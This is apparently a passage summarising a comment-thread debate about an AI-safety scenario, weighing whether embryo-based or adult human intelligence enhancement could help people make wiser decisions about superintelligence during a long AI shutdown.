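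The reader thought the alternatives were much weaker. If everyone's IQ were 45 points lower, people might build superintelligence without noticing the danger, so people with IQs 45 points higher might have options that nobody has thought of yet. The reader saw enhancement as the answer to the authors' question of what people would do with the extra time in a long shutdown, and compared building superintelligence at the present level of ability to making an irreversible decision while drunk. Smarter people might also decide to wait longer, or find an alternative to building it.

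The author had in mind a small group of brilliant children, while the reader was imagining a gain for most of humanity. The author thought a worldwide gain of 45 points was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even under a century-long ban on AI. Parents would first have to stop finding the technology abhorrent, which might not happen until the first enhanced children had grown up.

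This is a strong objection to waiting for a wiser population, but a weaker one to training a few hundred enhanced alignment researchers, which wouldn't require most parents to approve. However, the smaller programme wouldn't create the enhanced majority that the reader hopes would restrain the reckless few.

The author also doubted that enhanced people would be more cautious, since many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic already have high IQs. That is weak evidence, because many people who work on AI safety do too. The analogy with drunkenness is not much stronger, because a drunk person knows roughly when she will be sober and can usually wait safely, while a shutdown might collapse before the enhanced people are ready.

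Other readers asked why the main scenario left out adult enhancement, even though the scenario allows ten years and includes AI systems that can speed up science. They mentioned gene editing, uploading and brain–computer interfaces. An author didn't expect interfaces to add 45 or 60 IQ points, but another member of the team accepted that the scenario was probably missing some important technologies. One reader, kman, who had co-written a well-known post on editing adults' genes, now called the post "very overly optimistic". He still wanted a huge project on adult enhancement, but thought embryo methods were much more likely to work within the next couple of decades.

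Plan A could still suit methods of enhancing adults better than it suggests. It keeps AI near human level for years while people still make the decisions, and Shulman thought early AGI might help develop uploading during such a period. A treatment that worked by 2036 would give existing researchers four years to use it before superintelligence, provided the AI systems speeding up the biological research were safe enough to trust with it.
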